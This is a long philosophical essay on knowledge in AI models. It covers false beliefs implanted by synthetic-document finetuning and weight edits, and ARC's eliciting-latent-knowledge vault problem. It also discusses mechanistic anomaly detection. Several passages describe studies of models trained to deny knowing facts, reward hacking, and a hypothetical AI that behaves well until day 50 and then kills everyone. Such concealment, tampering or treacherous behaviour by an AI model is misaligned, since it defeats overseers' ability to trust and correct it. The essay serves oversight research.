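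A duplicate language model with no past has a weaker claim to knowledge than Swampman. Swampman's belief about the pool comes from looking at it, but his belief that Paris is the capital of France came from the lightning, which would have produced the same belief if the capital had been Lyon. Sosa's verdict is plausible for the first belief but much less so for the second. The duplicate model has only beliefs of the second kind, apart from what it reads in a conversation. A defender of a time-slice theory could say that these beliefs support one another, since each fits with thousands of others. But a duplicate of a model trained on a long, consistent fantasy would have beliefs that fit together just as well.

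### Putting a belief in on purpose

Engineers can also give a model a belief without giving it any contact with the fact. Early editing methods treated part of a network as a table of facts. One layer receives a vector k that stands for a subject, such as France, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. The result carries information that later layers use to produce "Paris". If an engineer wants the layer to give a different result, v, she can make this change in its simplest form:

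new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

Here kᵀ is k written as a row, and kᵀk is a single number. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. Multiplying it by a vector at right angles to k gives the same result as before, so the edit leaves some other facts unchanged. Later versions, such as AlphaEdit, add conditions that protect more of them.

Synthetic document finetuning instead uses ordinary training. The engineer writes several paragraphs about a world in which some claim is true. A language model turns them into thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and the engineer trains the target model on these. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, typically used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

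They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with putting the claim in the model's instructions. Most of their tests used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible reports of recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

If the model had only learned to repeat a sentence, it would have no belief that could be warranted or unwarranted. So Slocum and colleagues tested whether it used the claim when the prompt didn't mention it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. The instructed models and the ones trained on documents generally answered as if cakes were baked at 450°F, but the AlphaEdit models usually didn't.

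In the next tests, the researchers either told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The instructed models often gave the claim up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was blatantly false. Longer reasoning hardly helped models reject the claim, and they changed sides partway through in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. But belief in one setting didn't guarantee belief in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

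Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. These probes generally classed the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and included in the test 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

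Later work is more mixed. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to believe any claim that appears between certain markers in its instructions. After training on 10,000 claims, it believed new ones 86 per cent of the time on simple questions, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. It abandoned claims more easily when a user disagreed than models trained on a single claim did. But the single-claim models became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, which would worry a reliabilist even if the implanted claim were true.

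Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then described it favourably. But when further training taught them to reward hack, they became broadly misaligned, which the documents were supposed to prevent. Jose and Stastny concluded that synthetic documents can add new associations but don't easily override old ones. A model can therefore appear to hold a belief that doesn't guide its later learning as expected.

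### A bridge finished in 1791

Suppose an engineer needs a false claim for an experiment and makes up the claim that masons finished a certain village bridge in 1791. By coincidence, the claim is true. She trains a model on documents that repeat the date. Another laboratory trains a copy of the original model on a local history whose author took the date from the parish accounts. Both models now answer "1791" and use the date in other tasks.

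Both models have a true belief with the same content, even on most accounts on which content depends on history. The original model had already learned about bridges and dates, and it had learned about this bridge from a guidebook that didn't say when the bridge was built. The engineer used the bridge's name in its ordinary sense. Only the combination is new, and Millikan's account allows new combinations to have content.

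But if the masons had taken until 1793, the historian would have written 1793 and the second model would have learned that date, while the first would still have learned 1791. A reliabilist can say that inventing dates rarely leads to true beliefs, while reading parish accounts usually does. A proper functionalist can say that the engineer wasn't aiming at truth in producing the documents. On either view, the second model's belief may have warrant and the first model's doesn't.

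The two models could even be duplicates. Suppose the engineer's documents happen to match the local history word for word, and both laboratories train in exactly the same way. They will then get the same weights, as the surveyor's and forester's engineers did. Those engineers' models were about different subjects, rents and heights, but both of these models have learned about the same bridge, so this case separates warrant from content more cleanly. On a time-slice theory, either both models know the date or neither does.

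Even the second model may not know it, because the same training would have instilled the engineer's fiction just as readily. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and found no strong effect on belief. They also put a notice at the top of each document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the blatantly false claims. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false come to believe it. One of their false claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won gold in the 100 metres. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the research, belief persisted when the documents appeared to come from a debunked conspiracy website,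 and specific corrections reduced it only to an average of 39.9 per cent across six claims.

So the second model resembles a child who believes everything she reads but gets her books from an honest librarian. The process that gave her a belief was reliable if we describe it as believing what this librarian gives her, but not if we describe it more broadly as believing whatever she reads. Reliabilists have no agreed rule for choosing between such descriptions. If the second model's belief has warrant, most of the credit belongs to the historian and to whoever chose the text.

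Suppose a careful engineer does the librarian's job, checking the parish accounts herself before she implants the date. Plantinga's conditions seem to hold, since she designed the change to produce a true belief and it did. Feldman thought such conditions were too weak, as exapologist (2010) explains in *Another Counterexample to Plantinga's Proper Functionalism*. He imagined a designer who builds a person so that true beliefs about prime numbers come to her whenever she hears the word "prime". These beliefs seem to have little warrant, although they meet Plantinga's conditions. The objection is convincing for a person, who would normally learn about primes by calculating or from a teacher, but less so for a language model, because nearly all its lasting beliefs come from somebody's decision to change its weights. The date the engineer implanted therefore seems no worse than the date from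 the local history.

### Using an answer and trusting it

Someone who only wants to find out what a model believes doesn't need to know whether its beliefs count as knowledge. An engineer whose smart oven burns cakes wants to learn that its model believes cakes bake at 450°F, even though this false belief isn't knowledge on any theory. Similarly, a historian who already has the parish accounts can learn that either model has the right date, and the difference in warrant between them doesn't matter to her.

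How a date got into a model matters to someone who can't check the date. If the careless engineer implants made-up dates for 100 bridges, choosing each year at random from the correct 50-year period, about two will be right. If the local history is right about 98 of the bridges, a visitor has good reason to believe a model trained on it and almost none to believe the engineer's model, even though both are right about the bridge finished in 1791.

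If the two models are duplicates, they give all the same answers. A visitor who knew this, and knew that the local history was reliable, could trust them equally, even if one had never learned from anybody who checked the accounts. She needs evidence that the answers are correct, and a model's training history is only one source of it. The careless engineer's next update would still deserve less trust than the historian's next chapter.

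Examining the weights is a poor substitute for that evidence. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied a set of models that included 20 with implanted false claims. It found that narrow training leaves traces in a model's internal activity, which researchers can read by comparing it with the original model's. Such a trace may show that a model was trained heavily on one subject, but not whether what it learned was true. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had recently learned something, described as true in some cases and false in others, and asked them to identify it. The models mentioned the implanted claim at similar rates in both cases. A visitor who found that a model had recently been trained on the history of one bridge would still have to ask who wrote the documents, or look up the date herself.

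## Whether eliciting latent knowledge requires a predictor's history

Researchers who work on eliciting latent knowledge worry about facts that people can't check as easily as a visitor can look up a bridge's date. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of a vault.

### The vault and two reporters

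An AI system controls the vault's doors, sensors and other equipment to protect a diamond. Its main part, the predictor, is a network that takes footage from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and leave with the real one. The predicted footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal, so people would approve the sequence. But the predictor could hardly get that footage right without representing the picture somewhere in its calculations.

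ARC therefore wants to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Engineers can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. One, the direct translator, translates what the predictor's states imply about the diamond into human terms. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

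Suppose, to simplify, that one unit in the predictor is 1 when the diamond is in the room, and another is 1 when the camera shows a diamond. The translator reads the first unit and the simulator reads the second. If the two units agree in all 1,000 training clips, both reporters answer every question correctly. When a thief puts up a convincing picture of the diamond, the first unit is 0 and the second is 1, so the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If such a picture had fooled the people labelling even one training clip, the simulator would have given the same wrong answer as they did and got a lower loss than the translator.

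Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters, and for each they described a possible predictor that would make it fail. For example, if a predictor describes the room atom by atom, finding the diamond in its description may take more calculation than imitating a person.

### What ARC means by "know"

Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks when they first say that the predictor knows about the tampering. In an appendix they write that they "don't pretend to have a formal definition" of knowledge, and that human judgement has to decide for now. But their statement of the goal depends on the word, because a solution must produce a model that never gives an answer when it unambiguously "knows" that another is better.

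They list features that together strongly suggest that a model knew better, instead of giving a definition. The question is about something in the world with observable effects, such as the diamond's absence, and the model understands how people talk about it. Something in the model's computation correlates robustly with the diamond's absence, and this correlation helps cause the model's low loss. On the input in question, the model's output also gets a much lower loss than it would have if the diamond were still there. They don't claim that any of these features is necessary for knowledge.

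Although loss is a term from training, an engineer could calculate it for a predictor created by lightning and find out which of the predictor's states kept it low. She would have to choose the loss function and the footage herself, whereas a trained predictor's history would suggest both. The list is therefore compatible with a history-free account but doesn't rule out a historical one.

Christiano and colleagues also leave open what makes a translation correct. They suggest in a footnote that the predictor's model of the world and a person's model each have some "real" correspondence to the world that makes their predictions good. The translator should follow the first correspondence from the predictor to the world, then the second from the world to the person's concepts. They admit they can't specify this precisely or say why such a translation should exist. Historical and history-free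 accounts of content would specify these correspondences in different ways.

### Identical predictors with different pasts

Exact duplicates seem to give ARC a reason to prefer a history-free account. A reporter that reads only activations, the numbers that a predictor's units compute, can be written as:

answer = R(activations, question)

The activations depend only on the predictor's weights and input, so if two predictors have the same weights and receive the same footage, the reporter must give the same answers for both. Now suppose that, because of their different pasts, one predictor knows that the diamond is gone and the other doesn't. The reporter must attribute this knowledge to both or to neither, so it will be wrong about one of them. A reporter of this kind can therefore be right about every predictor only if what a predictor knows doesn't depend on its past.

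This argument assumes that both predictors share one reporter. An overseer who knows how each predictor was trained can build a separate reporter for each. For the two networks that reached identical weights, one trained on rents and the other on trees, the reporters would differ only in their unit labels, with one answering in hundreds of pounds and the other in metres. The overseer could also use a single reporter and give it the predictor's history as a third input. The argument therefore applies only to reporters that are neither built for a particular history nor given one as input.

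On a history-free account, a reporter that reads only activations would also go wrong if those two networks were in different settings, as they are while people use one for flats and the other for trees. On any account, whoever builds a reporter has to give it some information about the predictor's surroundings. ARC's proposed training does this by having people label events in the predictor's own vault.

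The argument isolates the role of history only if both predictors are in the same setting. Suppose the vault's owner runs a trained predictor alongside an exact duplicate created by lightning. When a thief takes the diamond and puts up the picture, the reporter's output states that both predictors know the diamond is gone. On standard teleosemantics, this is wrong about the duplicate, which knows nothing, but the owner has still learned that the diamond is gone.

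A historical account would also make ARC's requirement too easy to meet. The requirement excludes an answer only if the model knows that another one is better, so it excludes no answers from a duplicate that knows nothing. A human simulator attached to the duplicate would satisfy the requirement while telling the owner that her diamond was safe. She therefore needs a sense of "know" that covers duplicates, even if it isn't the everyday sense. She also might not know a predictor's past, since a downloaded weights file may come with no record of its training, or a forged one.

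### Rewarded only for pixels

Historical accounts also face a difficulty with ordinary trained predictors. Gradient descent adjusted the predictor's weights to make its pixel predictions more accurate. A real diamond and a picture of one had the same effect on the loss if they produced the same pixels. So the predictor's states may have only the function of tracking pixels, and may contain nothing about diamonds for a reporter to translate.

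This resembles the worry that a language model's states track only text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution favoured reproduction, but humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. A teleosemanticist can similarly say that training retained a state because tracking the diamond helped the predictor predict the pixels correctly.

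Whether tracking the diamond improves prediction depends on the footage. Suppose that in some training clips the thief's picture tears an hour after the theft and reveals an empty pedestal. A predictor that registers only what the camera shows will wrongly predict a diamond behind the tear, so training will favour a state that occurs when the diamond is gone, even while the camera still shows one. If the diamond's absence never affects later footage, training will not favour such a state. On a history-free account, the predictor would then probably not know about the theft either.

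It is less plausible that the state represents a future pattern of pixels if the predictor uses the same state to predict what several cameras will show from different angles and whether an alarm under the pedestal will go off. The diamond's absence would make all these predictions correct, but no single pattern of pixels would. One could still say that the state represents a pattern of pixels, just as one could say that the frog's signal represents a pattern on its retina.

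### A break-in unlike any in training

Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. If training included nothing like it, the predictor may predict the attack through a state that has never occurred before. Training can't have retained that state because of anything the state did, so on a historical account it may have no function and no content. This would be a serious gap, because the owner most needs a reporter for attacks that nobody has thought of.

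Millikan's chameleon suggests a reply, since its new shade of brown gets a function from the mechanism that produced it. Training may have given the predictor general machinery for predicting a camera's behavior from the condition of its parts, and kept that machinery because its predictions were correct. If so, when the machinery produces a new state in response to a new attack, that state inherits the function of corresponding to the attack.

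The reply works only if the predictor uses that machinery to foresee the attack. It might instead foresee the attack by luck, through units that never affected the loss during training. On a historical account, the resulting state would then have no content, although it would be just as useful to the owner. Old representations can also acquire new uses. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a part of the visual system that may have evolved to represent faces and objects and now also serves reading. But people have to learn to read, and a network's representations usually acquire new uses through further training, whereas the predictor has to foresee the attack with the weights it already has.

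### Rival readings of the same activity

A history-free account needs another way to explain why one reading of the predictor's activity is right. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accuracy on test sentences can't show which reading is right. People can only label sentences whose truth they know, so a state that tracks whether a sentence is both true and easily verified online will do as well on the test as a state that tracks truth. Requiring the reading to be logically consistent isn't enough either, because a state that tracks what most Westerners believe may be nearly as consistent.

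Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found a simpler failure in probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to tell from a model's activity whether a sentence was true. The training sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes had not found a general representation of truth.

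Some entrants to the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 ELK contest proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because the human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same. *ELK prize results*, ARC's review of the entries, describes a reporter that could earn this reward without being truthful. It would use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that could have produced the footage. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state and always fit the footage, but they would not reliably indicate what had really happened.

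A predictor's past would exclude this random reading, because training didn't retain the predictor's states for their value as random numbers. The past helps less in choosing between the translator and the simulator. In ordinary training clips the diamond was both in the room and on the screen, so an engineer can't work out from the clips which of the two a unit tracks. She has to test the unit in a case where the diamond is in only one of those places, for instance by changing the unit's activity and checking whether the predictor then expects an empty pedestal behind the tear, and she could run the same test on a duplicate that had no past.

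### This diamond or a replica

Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a replica that no instrument can distinguish from the original. The owner wants the stone her grandmother left her, and which stone that is depends on the past. The predictor would respond to both stones in the same way, just as Swampman would to Davidson's wife and a perfect lookalike. An account that leaves out history therefore seems unable to explain how the predictor could have a state about this particular diamond.

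Christiano and colleagues discuss similar cases. They think that if somebody secretly replaces a chair with one chosen to look identical, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They want a reporter to distinguish a person who is still there from a lookalike who has replaced a kidnapped person. They allow that it may be unclear whether an object an AI built atom by atom counts as a strawberry, but they would still want to know that it didn't come from a strawberry plant.

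These questions all concern an object's past, not the predictor's. The predictor receives the planned actions and footage from before the theft, and can infer from them that a thief will swap one stone for another. An accidental duplicate given the same inputs would be in the same state, even if it had existed for only a minute.

The predictor's own past matters more if the theft came before the footage. Suppose a predictor trained for a year on footage of the original diamond, and the thief swapped the diamond last night while the camera was off. On a historical account, the predictor's state this morning may still be about the original. An accidental duplicate of the predictor that starts work this morning has had no contact with the original diamond, even indirectly, so on the same account its state can't be about that diamond. A history-free account has to treat the two predictors alike.

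The owner can ask her question without settling this. When she asks whether her diamond is on the pedestal, "her diamond" refers to the original because of her own dealings with it. The reporter needs only some sign of the exchange in the predictor's activity, but in this case neither predictor's activity contains one.

### Definitions that ignore history

Researchers who look for knowledge or belief inside language models mostly use definitions that don't mention a model's past. For example, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria in 2023 that *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. On her criteria, a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The forester's network meets at least the first two criteria for rents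 as soon as the letting agency starts using it, whatever it was trained on.

*Representation in large language models* objects that Harding ties each representation to a task, which makes her verdicts less general. This may be an advantage in the vault case, because an engineer can take predicting pixels as the task and still find that the predictor uses information about the diamond to perform it.

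Harding's third criterion requires a standard of error, which Millikan thought only history could supply. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes another possible source. Suppose a simple circuit that checks whether two faces have the same expression describes part of a network almost perfectly. For one pair of different faces, the network enters the state that normally accompanies matching faces, and then gives the wrong answer. It is natural to use the simple circuit as the standard and say that the network has misrepresented the faces as matching. However, a more complicated circuit could treat that pair as an exception and describe the network perfectly, and by that standard the network would have made no error. This is the disjunction problem again, and a defender of the history-free account has to explain why the simpler description sets the standard.

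Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements for a model's internal state to count as belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate where the model ought to have true beliefs, and coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations of sentences. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in deciding what to output. They considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable given the model's training data instead of accurate, but decided against it because reasonableness is harder to test and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than reasonable ones do.

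Training history still helps a researcher choose test sentences, since she needs some that the model should get right. If a model was trained on a long fantasy, its beliefs might fail a test about the real world, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that reasonableness might be a better standard for models trained on specially chosen data. So a researcher who didn't know the model's past might choose the wrong test, but this doesn't mean that the past is part of what makes the model's states beliefs.

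Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by a calculation. They take the correct and plausible incorrect answers to a question, pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, and score all the answers using information from the model. The model's knowledge is:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

If a question has two correct answers, "NYC" and "New York City", and three incorrect ones, there are six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A model that ranks five of them correctly has a K of about 0.83. The definition doesn't require warrant, so an answer that a model acquired by luck counts as much as one it learned from a good source.

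A model's K depends on how the researcher scores the answers. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, while an internal score can also use its activations. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They trained a simple classifier on other questions to produce the internal score. On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the internal score than with the best external one. The difference was 57 per cent for a Gemma model and 14 per cent for a Llama model. In 9 per cent of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

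These last cases might not count as representation under Harding's criteria, because it isn't clear that the model uses the information for anything. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, a system's states can correlate strongly with something in the world without representing it. The vault's owner might still be glad to have the information, but a correlation the predictor doesn't rely on can fail in a new situation without making the predicted footage any worse, and a reporter that relied on it would then mislead her.

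### Experiments with known answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on ARC's problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model had to judge whether a sum was right. When the prompt contained Bob, it learned to accept a sum only if the first digit was one too high. Fine-tuning eight original models on each of 12 tasks produced 96 "quirky" models.

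The researchers then trained probes on a model's activity in Alice's prompts and tested them in Bob's. In Alice's prompts the truth and the model's output were normally the same, so a probe could have learned to predict either, much as ARC's reporter could become a translator or a simulator. Probes on the middle layers usually predicted the truth, even when the model's output was false.

To measure this, Mallen and colleagues used the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. They compared the result with a floor, from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, from a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts:

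gap recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 0.4 and the ceiling 0.9, a probe that scored 0.775 would recover 75 per cent of the gap. The best method recovered 89 per cent overall, and 75 per cent when the test questions were harder than those used to train the probe. The models were small and their errors followed simple rules, so the results don't show that probes would work on ARC's predictor.

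In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later trained a model to give hints about a word that never appeared in its training data or prompt. They could recover the word either by questioning the model or by examining its activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as that the user is female, but to deny knowing it. In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue it, without examining its activations. The model often revealed the fact.

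More recent methods differ in where they put the reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, rather than a separate probe, to report what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) first locates states that seem to carry knowledge, then tests whether they affect the model's behaviour or merely correlate with the truth. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

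In the experiments with quirky models and secrets, the researchers knew what a model should know because they had trained it, so they could use its training history to check what they elicited. If an exact duplicate of a quirky model had no past, the same probe would still recover the same share of the gap. The vault's owner has no such check for a new kind of break-in, because nobody trained the predictor on one and she can't see behind the picture.

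## Defining knowledge by what explains a predictor's accuracy

The vault's owner may have plenty of footage from nights when the diamond was certainly safe, though she can't label footage of a break-in that nobody has thought of. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano proposed finding out why the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond on those safe nights, then checking whether the same explanation holds when it forecasts a diamond on a new night. Researchers wouldn't have to find a unit that means "diamond", and they could run the same check on a predictor with no training history.

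### The normal reason

The method needs a reference distribution, a set of inputs on which people are confident that nothing is wrong. In the vault example, each input is footage and a planned sequence of actions. The researchers add a simple test to the end of the predictor, so that the combined calculation outputs 1 if the predicted footage shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't.

On the reference distribution, the output is usually 1. This needs explaining because an image of a diamond is a very particular pattern of millions of pixels, which has to stay the same from frame to frame and agree across cameras. Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the weights produce this pattern from these inputs. For example, a predictor might calculate how light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC is looking for what it calls a heuristic argument and doesn't require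 a proof. A heuristic argument works through the computation to estimate the result, but further information could overturn it.

The researchers then take a new input on which the output is 1 and ask whether the explanation still accounts for it. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The predicted picture doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms does, so the old explanation no longer applies. In outline:

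normal reason = E(model, reference distribution)

verdict = V(model, normal reason, new input)

The verdict therefore depends on the model, the reference distribution and the new input, but not on the training run. Christiano writes that the weights "screen off the training process", meaning that once we have the weights, we can explain what the network does without knowing where they came from. A trained predictor and its accidental duplicate get the same verdict on every input if the researchers use the same reference distribution for both.

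In practice, a network may predict a diamond for many reasons, and the reference distribution may include a few cases of tampering. Christiano suggests choosing a number ε larger than the share of cases tampering could account for. The researchers consider every part of the explanation that explains at least 1 − ε of the effect by itself. If any of these parts fails to explain the new prediction, they treat the prediction as suspicious.

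Suppose that in 95 per cent of the reference cases the diamond appears on camera because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.9 per cent because a lock stopped a thief, and in 0.1 per cent because of a picture. If ε is 1 per cent, the researchers can leave out the picture and still account for 99.9 per cent of the effect, so a new prediction that depends on a picture is suspicious. They can't leave out the lock, because they would then account for only 95.1 per cent. But if the diamond's appearance had 200 equally common causes, they could leave out any one of them, and any ordinary night would be suspicious. They would then need a smaller ε, and a cleaner reference distribution to justify it.

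In a comment on the post, Christiano connected this method with knowledge by claiming that if every small explanation of the model's normal behaviour also applies to the new input, the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening. So, roughly, a predictor knows that something is wrong when some small explanation of its ordinary predictions doesn't apply to the new input. Christiano regards "know" here as an informal word that researchers can drop if it causes trouble. This sense of "know" doesn't involve warrant, and it applies to duplicates too, as the vault's owner needs it to.

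### One network and two reference distributions

The same weights can have different normal reasons, depending on the reference clips. Suppose two museums use copies of one predictor. The first museum's reference clips all come from nights without burglars, while the second's include attempted burglaries that locks and guards defeated. Both museums consider a plan that would stop a burglar by locking a door. This is a normal reason for the diamond to appear on camera at the second museum, but a new one at the first, so the plan is suspicious there. Christiano regards the first museum's result as a severe problem, because a clever new defence could look as suspicious as tampering.

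A bad reference distribution can also hide tampering. If 5 per cent of the second museum's clips showed a picture of the diamond and nobody had noticed, researchers who set ε at 1 per cent would have to include the picture in the explanation. A thief who used a picture would then not set off an alarm.

So on this definition, what a predictor knows depends partly on what someone chose to treat as normal. That is odd for knowledge in the everyday sense, since whether a guard knows about a theft doesn't depend on which other nights we compare with the night of the theft. It seems better to say that the method detects unusual causes, and that the owner's choice of clips makes an unusual cause a sign of theft. The owner must know that the diamond was there on the nights in those clips, so some facts about the past matter. But these facts concern the diamond, and the owner could collect the clips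 after the predictor arrived, from footage it had never trained on.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who works with Christiano, described a possible way to allow new defences. The owner wants the camera to show the diamond for the normal reason, but she doesn't mind why the diamond is still in the vault. Suppose a camera and a weight sensor each register a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would register it a quarter of the time, but they do so half the time because the diamond affects both. Any good explanation of their agreement has to include this common cause, but it can leave out the rare occasions when unrelated faults affected both sensors at once. If a thief tampers with each sensor separately, this explanation accounts for each reading but not for their agreement. If a new kind of lock keeps the diamond in place, the normal explanation of the agreement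 still applies. Christiano had put this idea aside until ARC had a more exact notion of explanation.

### Selected for accuracy, or accurate because of how it works

Historical accounts of content rely on a different kind of explanation, which Christiano calls teleological. The predictor expects diamonds to stay put because engineers trained it to match reality, and in reality diamonds do stay put. This may be true, but it doesn't help the owner with a new break-in. Similarly, if a choir director rejects everyone who can't sing in tune, that explains why the choir has no bad singers, but we can't learn from it how any member stays in tune, or whether she will do so with a cold.

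The explanation by selection applies equally to a predictor that tracks the diamond and to one that tracks only what the camera shows, if both did equally well in training. It also remains true during the break-in, because the engineers still trained the predictor on ordinary nights. A mechanistic explanation describes particular steps in the computation, and the researchers can check whether that description is true on the new input.

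Xu and Filan discussed an AI that checks each day whether it has reached day 50, behaves well if it hasn't, and otherwise kills everyone. If training covers only the first 40 days, any mechanistic explanation of the AI's good behaviour has to include the fact that the check came back negative every day. On day 50 the check comes back positive, so the explanation fails, and an overseer could stop the AI without knowing what it was about to do. An explanation that cited only the AI's rewards for good behaviour wouldn't reveal the change, because it would still be true on day 50 that the AI had been rewarded.

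An explanation can appeal to goals even if it leaves out training. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, considers the explanation that the cameras will show a diamond because a competent AI wants them to. This explanation holds whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the footage, but he doubts that ARC can exclude such explanations entirely. We expect to find food in a shop because its staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves, even though few of us could describe the supply chain. A concise explanation of events in a world full of people will include some appeals to goals and competence, and Matolcsi never learned how many ARC would allow.

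### When the normal reason holds and the diamond is gone

Ramana Kumar objected in a comment on Christiano's post that a mechanistic explanation is not teleological or otherwise sensitive to what a model's states refer to. It may therefore still hold after the diamond is gone. Suppose the explanation of the predictor's ordinary forecasts mentions circuits that seem to track lasting objects. These circuits may only have done something similar to tracking on the reference distribution, or they may track objects by a standard that people would reject, under which a replica counts as the same diamond. Either way, the circuits could work as usual during a theft, and the owner would get no warning.

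Christiano replied that it is enough for one sufficiently complete explanation to fail on the new input, even if others still hold. In Kumar's case, he said, the predictor might simply be wrong about what the camera would show, and engineers could then train it on the new footage. If it correctly predicted that a theft would leave the picture undisturbed, it would have to calculate this somehow, and he expected that calculation to differ from the usual one. In the post itself, he argues that even an atomically exact replica would change the explanation for what the camera shows. An untouched diamond looks the same in the next frame because small disturbances don't rearrange its atoms, while a replica looks the same because somebody carefully copied the diamond.

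This reply is convincing if the predictor represents the exchange of stones. If the thief swapped the stones while the camera was off, the normal reason holds and the diamond is gone, as Kumar feared, but then the predictor doesn't know about the theft. The difficult case is a predictor whose calculation depends on the theft, but for which every small explanation covers both thefts and ordinary nights.

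Christiano had found no such case and suspected that there were none. In the mathematical examples he knew of, whenever something could happen by two clearly different mechanisms, there was also an efficient way to tell them apart. For example, in one test for prime numbers, a number n passes if xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for each whole number x that we try. Every prime passes, but so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). A small change to the test separates primes from Carmichael numbers. But Christiano couldn't say why it should always be possible to tell two mechanisms apart efficiently, and a few examples from mathematics are weak evidence about large predictors.

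Kumar also complained that nobody could refute the approach. Under ARC's definition, the usual explanation cannot apply if the predictor knows that the diamond is unsafe, so ARC seemed to have solved the problem by redefining "know". Christiano answered that a definition can still fail to match clear cases. For example, someone might find a model that obviously distinguishes two situations although no explanation separates them. More importantly, someone might describe a predictor that carries out a complicated plan to fool the sensors while every explanation of its normal behaviour still applies, and then the approach would have failed whatever "know" means.

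### Accuracy by chance

Some accurate systems have no mechanism that makes them accurate. ARC has proposed a way to measure how much an explanation explains, which it calls surprise accounting, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so correctly guessing a coin toss has a surprise of one bit. An explanation can make something less surprising, but may itself contain surprising claims, so we add the two:

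total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once we accept it

Suppose a network is just a table of answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and all the answers are correct. If we treat each answer as a coin toss, getting them all right has a surprise of 1,000 bits. We could explain this by listing the table's entries, which would reduce the surprise to zero. But the list takes one bit per entry, so the explanation and the remaining surprise still total 1,000 bits.

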